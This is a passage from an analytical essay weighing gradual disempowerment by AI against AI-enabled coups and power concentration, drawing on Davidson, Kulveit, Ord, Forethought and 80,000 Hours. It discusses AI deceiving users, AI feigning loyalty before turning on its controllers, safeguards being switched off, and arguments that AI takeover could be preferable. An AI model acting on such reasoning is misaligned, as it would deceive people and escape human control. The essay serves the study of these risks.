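Davidson then made the strongest case he could for the view he had been criticising. He imagined about 20 frontier AI companies spread across several rival blocs, with hundreds more firms adapting their models for customers. In this scenario, the AI systems don't seek power but aren't fully aligned with their users. Anyone who wants to compete has to use them, and they divert more than 99 per cent of what they produce to ends that no human values.

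People's beliefs then change to fit what they are doing. Some decide that AI is entitled to pursue its own projects, and others stop caring what happens in 20 years. Most choose AI that plays down the danger, and they treat warnings as personal attacks. The people who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Reversing this would require hundreds of executives and officials to agree, but they don't expect to die, so they have little selfish reason to try. Rival countries can't check each other's AI, because a thorough inspection would give the inspecting AI access to secrets, and neither side trusts the other's AI with them.

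Davidson thought this was coherent but doubted that culture would change so much, because big cultural changes often happen as an older generation dies, and in this future the older generation might not die. Someone replied that old people usually lose their influence long before they die.

Davidson also considered a version of the argument in which alignment is solved. Companies know how to build truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers and governments prefer to hear that they are right. The companies deceive themselves about this too, so their own leaders are never warned. A minority with honest AI could invest and keep its share of the world's wealth, but that share might be under 1 per cent, and a majority could outvote it on how to use the resources of space. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still thought it a small risk, because AI has to be truthful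 where people can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to answers they can't check. Employees would also have strong reasons to want honest models for themselves.

This version drops the assumption his main argument relied on most, that leaders would have truthful advice and act on it. Another commenter asked why political leaders so regularly choose bad advisers now. If they keep doing so, owning the best AI in the world won't protect them much.

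### Would people resist?

Because gradual disempowerment would be slow, Davidson expects people to understand it better as it unfolds and to respond more effectively than they could now. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a broader objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026. He complains that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that they include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down.

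Jedlička argues that people act on what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Similarly, fear of AI could produce coalitions and political demands well before AI had replaced most workers. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that people cause by anticipating advanced AI. A trend that looks smooth in theory might then split, reverse or jump.

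The criticism is somewhat unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider attempts at correction but expect companies and governments to weaken them. But Jedlička is right that they say much less about how people would fight back than about how people would lose influence. Conflict could also end badly for the public. A government facing mass unrest over AI might take emergency powers, and people who had avoided gradual disempowerment could find themselves under a dictator.

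## Is the loss of influence the catastrophe, or a step towards one?

A country that escaped gradual disempowerment by submitting to a dictator would have exchanged one loss of influence for another. Whether it had gained anything depends on why losing influence is bad. The loss might be a disaster in itself, even if people went on to live comfortably. Or it might matter mainly because people without influence can't prevent a later catastrophe, such as a war or their own extinction.

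In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord offers a way to separate these possibilities. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but stays locked into a terrible form with little or no value. Any of these would be a terminal harm, an outcome that counts as the catastrophe itself, whatever follows it. A risk factor is a condition that matters because it raises the chance of a later catastrophe. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls a condition that lowers that chance a security factor.

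In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave war between great powers as an example of a risk factor, and guessed that ruling it out might remove a tenth of the existential risk humanity faces over the next hundred years. He thought mass unemployment caused by AI could be another, because governments under that much strain might turn to dangerous new ideologies. But he counted a permanent global tyranny as a loss of humanity's potential. So on his account the worst form of power concentration is itself a catastrophe, while the loss of work, where both arguments in this debate begin, could make one more likely.

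Whether losing influence counts as a catastrophe in itself makes a large difference to how much the risk seems to matter. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that power becomes permanently concentrated, and that humanity's chance of later going extinct is 10 per cent if it does and 5 per cent if it doesn't. The overall chance of extinction is then 6 per cent, so concentration has added 1 percentage point. If concentration is itself a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent plus 5 per cent of the remaining 80, or 24 per cent, and concentration has added 19 points. For someone who thought that concentration would destroy half the value of the future, the loss would be equivalent to 10 points. The same calculation applies to gradual disempowerment.

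### How the main works describe the harm

Kulveit and colleagues treat the loss of influence as both a catastrophe and a step towards one. They describe the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe, and add that it could plausibly lead to extinction, because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish. They even call relative disempowerment in the economy an enormous loss of human potential, though living standards might never fall. That fits Ord's definition of existential catastrophe if the rest of the economy does nothing worthwhile, as in their picture of vast computing projects that serve no human purpose, but less well if AI systems use those resources for something of value. They are more cautious about culture, where they treat the loss of influence as a risk factor. They write that a world in which AI makes most of what people read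 and watch is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but that people would find it harder to keep harmful ideologies in check.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch forecast a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that ended in extinction, through pollution, exhausted resources, war or all three. If losing control nearly always ended like that, it would hardly matter whether we treated the loss as a terminal harm or as a risk factor. In the invented example, concentration adds 19 points under either treatment if extinction is certain to follow it.

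Forethought calls an AI-enabled coup "deeply concerning in its own right", because a small group would have taken over a country illegitimately. It also worries that a leader who no longer needed allies could then commit atrocities, extend control to other countries and use AI to stay in power indefinitely. But a coup can be a grave wrong without being a terminal harm. If the country overthrew its new dictator after ten years, most of humanity's potential would be intact. The case for calling a coup terminal therefore depends on the aftermath being both global and permanent. Ord uses "risk factors" for things that make an existential catastrophe more likely, which could include a coup, whereas Forethought uses the phrase for conditions that make coups themselves more likely, such as secret loyalties in AI systems.

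80,000 Hours starts from the intuition that giving a handful of people control of the future is clearly wrong, and admits that its more specific arguments feel "more brittle". Two of these concern harms from the concentration of power itself. Almost everyone would unjustly lose their political say, and a narrower set of values and ways of life would shape the future. Other arguments depend on what the rulers do. They might commit atrocities, as the Khmer Rouge did when it murdered a quarter of all Cambodians, or stop questioning their own moral views, so that blind spots like those of the Romans or the Victorians became permanent policy. They would also be hard to remove, partly because a single world power would have no foreign enemies. 80,000 Hours treats the seizure of one institution, even a government, as a possible step towards all this, or as the last step if power is already concentrated.

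Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a different way slow damage could end in disaster. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Her scenario for 2040 combines manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, lost trust and the automation of nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. None of these harms would end civilisation on its own, so they are risk factors for the collapse, which is the terminal harm.

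Kulveit and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh's work as a forerunner, but the catastrophe they describe doesn't require a collapse. Governments and markets might work better than ever, with less crime and faster growth, yet stop serving people. An official watching for fragile institutions would be looking for the wrong thing. Making institutions more robust would help against the danger Kasirzadeh describes but might make gradual disempowerment harder to reverse.

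Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as taking a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", which seems to exclude anything gradual. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a forum post about Ord's and Nick Bostrom's definitions, asks whether a catastrophe has to be an event or look catastrophic. In a later talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord spoke more broadly of ways that humanity could permanently lose its entire potential, and a slow loss can be as permanent as a sudden one. In practice, people may not know which handover of power was the last one they could have undone.

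### Would good rulers make a difference?

According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopia, Ord also divides unrecoverable dystopias into those that nobody wants, those that a few people force on everyone else, and those that most people living in them want. Gradual disempowerment driven by competition would be the first kind, and a coup could lead to the second. But if culture changed until most people were glad to let AI rule, the result might not be a dystopia.

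In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson says that handing over control to AI could be a very good outcome, and complains that Kulveit and colleagues seem to assume it is bad. He argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that AI aligned with human interests could do better on all three counts. He compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He thinks refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake, and that handing it over might even increase people's effective control, because more of what they wanted would happen. But he would first want strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned.

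That still leaves Kulveit's question of whose wants the AI would serve. Davidson's case is strongest if everyone has an AI that represents their own interests, which he suggests as a remedy for several of the problems in the paper. It also matters whether people could reverse the handover. A population that can dismiss its AI administrators has delegated its influence without losing it. But some useful handovers may be irreversible. In the scenario Davidson wrote to make the best case for his opponents, rival countries could make a binding deal only by giving AI full military power.

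If the handover were permanent and the AI governed well, the answer would depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether to define it by the loss of potential or by the loss of expected value. Permanent rule by good AI could raise the expected value of the future, in which case it would not be a catastrophe by that measure. It would destroy humanity's potential only if governing ourselves is a large part of that potential. Kulveit and colleagues seem to think it is, since they describe people losing the ability to direct resources towards ends they have chosen. They assert this more than they argue for it, and Davidson's objection applies to this claim.

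Similar doubts apply to rule by a few well-meaning people. 80,000 Hours grants that AI could make everyone rich if the rulers allowed it, and that rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to censor or torture. Some might have taken power reluctantly, to stop a race to build unsafe AI. But rulers who started with good intentions would face no penalty for abandoning them, and 80,000 Hours doesn't find the reassuring arguments very compelling.

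In *New 80k problem profile*, a post announcing the profile, Hadshar, who wrote it, says she is moved most by common sense and a dislike of a universe with one dominant actor, which she calls "very woolly". She knows of more elaborate arguments on both sides. One is that any dictator might eventually reflect on morality and pursue the good. Another is that a single dictator might be too eccentric to do so, and most of the future's value would be lost. One reader replied that personal luxuries soon stop adding much to anyone's life, so on the scale of stars and galaxies most people's altruism would outweigh their selfishness. That may be true of most people, but those who seize power may be less altruistic than most.

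Davidson takes up that point in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a Forethought essay. He expects the average AI to behave better by human standards than the average person, because evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty, while developers try to reward kindness and honesty. But the fair comparison is between an AI that has seized power and a human who has. An AI takeover would suggest that alignment with human wants had failed badly, though training that failed to make the AI accept human control might still have given it fairly good values. A human willing to take over the world is more likely than most to be narcissistic, ruthless or sadistic. Humans are also more likely than a very capable AI to make enormous mistakes, unless they take its advice. Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

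He also gives serious reasons for doubt. Future AI may spend most of its training on automated tasks that reward productivity and only a little on being kind, so it might use the future for things almost worthless to people. A human dictator might also behave better once safely in power. On the LessWrong version of the essay, one commenter recalled that several people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better. The good behavior of current models doesn't settle the question because, as Davidson acknowledges, developers reward AI for appearing nice, and an AI that had taken over would no longer need to.

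His comparison doesn't fully apply to gradual disempowerment, because the AI systems that end up with power needn't have sought it. That removes one reason to expect them to have bad values, but competition would still favour whichever systems grew fastest. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that even aligned AI might lead to "growth for growth's sake", which nobody wants.

### How one outcome could lead to the other

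Automation can replace the people who might have resisted a coup, and attempts to help those people could also concentrate power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if workers lose their wages and the government supports them with taxes on AI, the government gains leverage over them as they lose their own over it. Whoever controls the government then controls nearly everyone's income. Davidson suggests giving each person a sum of money from AI taxes, requiring them to invest it and letting them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision every year. They would still need the state to protect their property, so the plan would reduce the danger but not remove it.

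Power concentration could also end with no human in charge. Forethought and 80,000 Hours both worry that a dictator could have AI preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. After the dictator died, AI systems might go on governing according to those goals, and no living human would have any influence over them. Extreme power concentration would then have become rule by AI, even though every system was still doing what the dictator had asked.

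A coup could give misaligned AI a chance to take power much sooner. Most people would oppose the plot, so the plotters couldn't recruit many human experts to check the AI they were relying on. They would also have to switch off safeguards designed to stop AI from helping anyone seize power. AI that had only pretended to be loyal could then turn on the coup's leaders, as Forethought warns. If the AI instead handed over power and kept obeying, that would be some evidence that it was aligned with the leaders, though it might just be waiting until it no longer needed them.

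### Centralise AI or spread it out?

Some ways of reducing one danger increase another. 80,000 Hours notes that a single AI developer would have no competitors and so less reason to neglect safety. Entrusting dangerous capabilities to one organisation would make it harder for anyone else to build biological weapons, and a world with one dominant country would have no great-power wars. But the same organisation or country would be well placed to take control of everything. Spreading AI among many companies and governments would make it harder to seize power, but they would compete, and competition is a major cause of gradual disempowerment.

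Whether concentration is treated as a terminal harm or only as a risk factor can reverse the policy advice. In the invented example, suppose concentration lowered the chance of later extinction from 5 per cent to 2 per cent instead of raising it to 10. If only extinction counts, concentration would reduce the overall risk by 0.6 of a percentage point, so it would be a security factor and centralisation would be a reasonable policy. If permanent concentration also counts as a catastrophe, it would still add 19 percentage points to the overall risk. People who agree on every forecast could therefore disagree about whether to merge the leading AI projects.

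The benefits of concentration also arrive only once somebody has won. The struggle before then could be the most dangerous part, since powerful people who expect to lose everything may gamble on unsafe AI or attack their rivals. 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear whether concentration would reduce other AI risks on balance. Forethought advises governments to centralise AI development only if they need to do so to reduce other risks, and to build protections against a coup into any central project.

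Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing AI revenues. A country that did this alone might fall behind, and the most powerful economies would then be those whose people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such limits need international coordination and would probably serve only as stopgaps. Enforcing them would also give governments more power, which someone could capture.

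Several measures avoid the worst of these conflicts. Independent audits of AI models could reveal tampering by a human or an AI, and so help against both coups and AI takeovers. They would do less about gradual disempowerment, which can happen even when every model is what its developer says it is. Hadshar suggests that transparency about who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, could help against several dangers. Kulveit and colleagues want similar information for their own reasons, including AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money it spends unsupervised. They and Davidson also like the idea of AI delegates that would faithfully represent individual people. If widely available, these delegates could help citizens notice a plot and keep up with institutions that had become too fast or complicated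 to follow.

A reader of Hadshar's post wanted superintelligence banned until people know how to make it safe, and complained that the profile had ignored this option. Hadshar replied that AI might concentrate power to a dangerous degree well before it became superintelligent, so a ban might have to cover less capable systems too, and begin quite soon.
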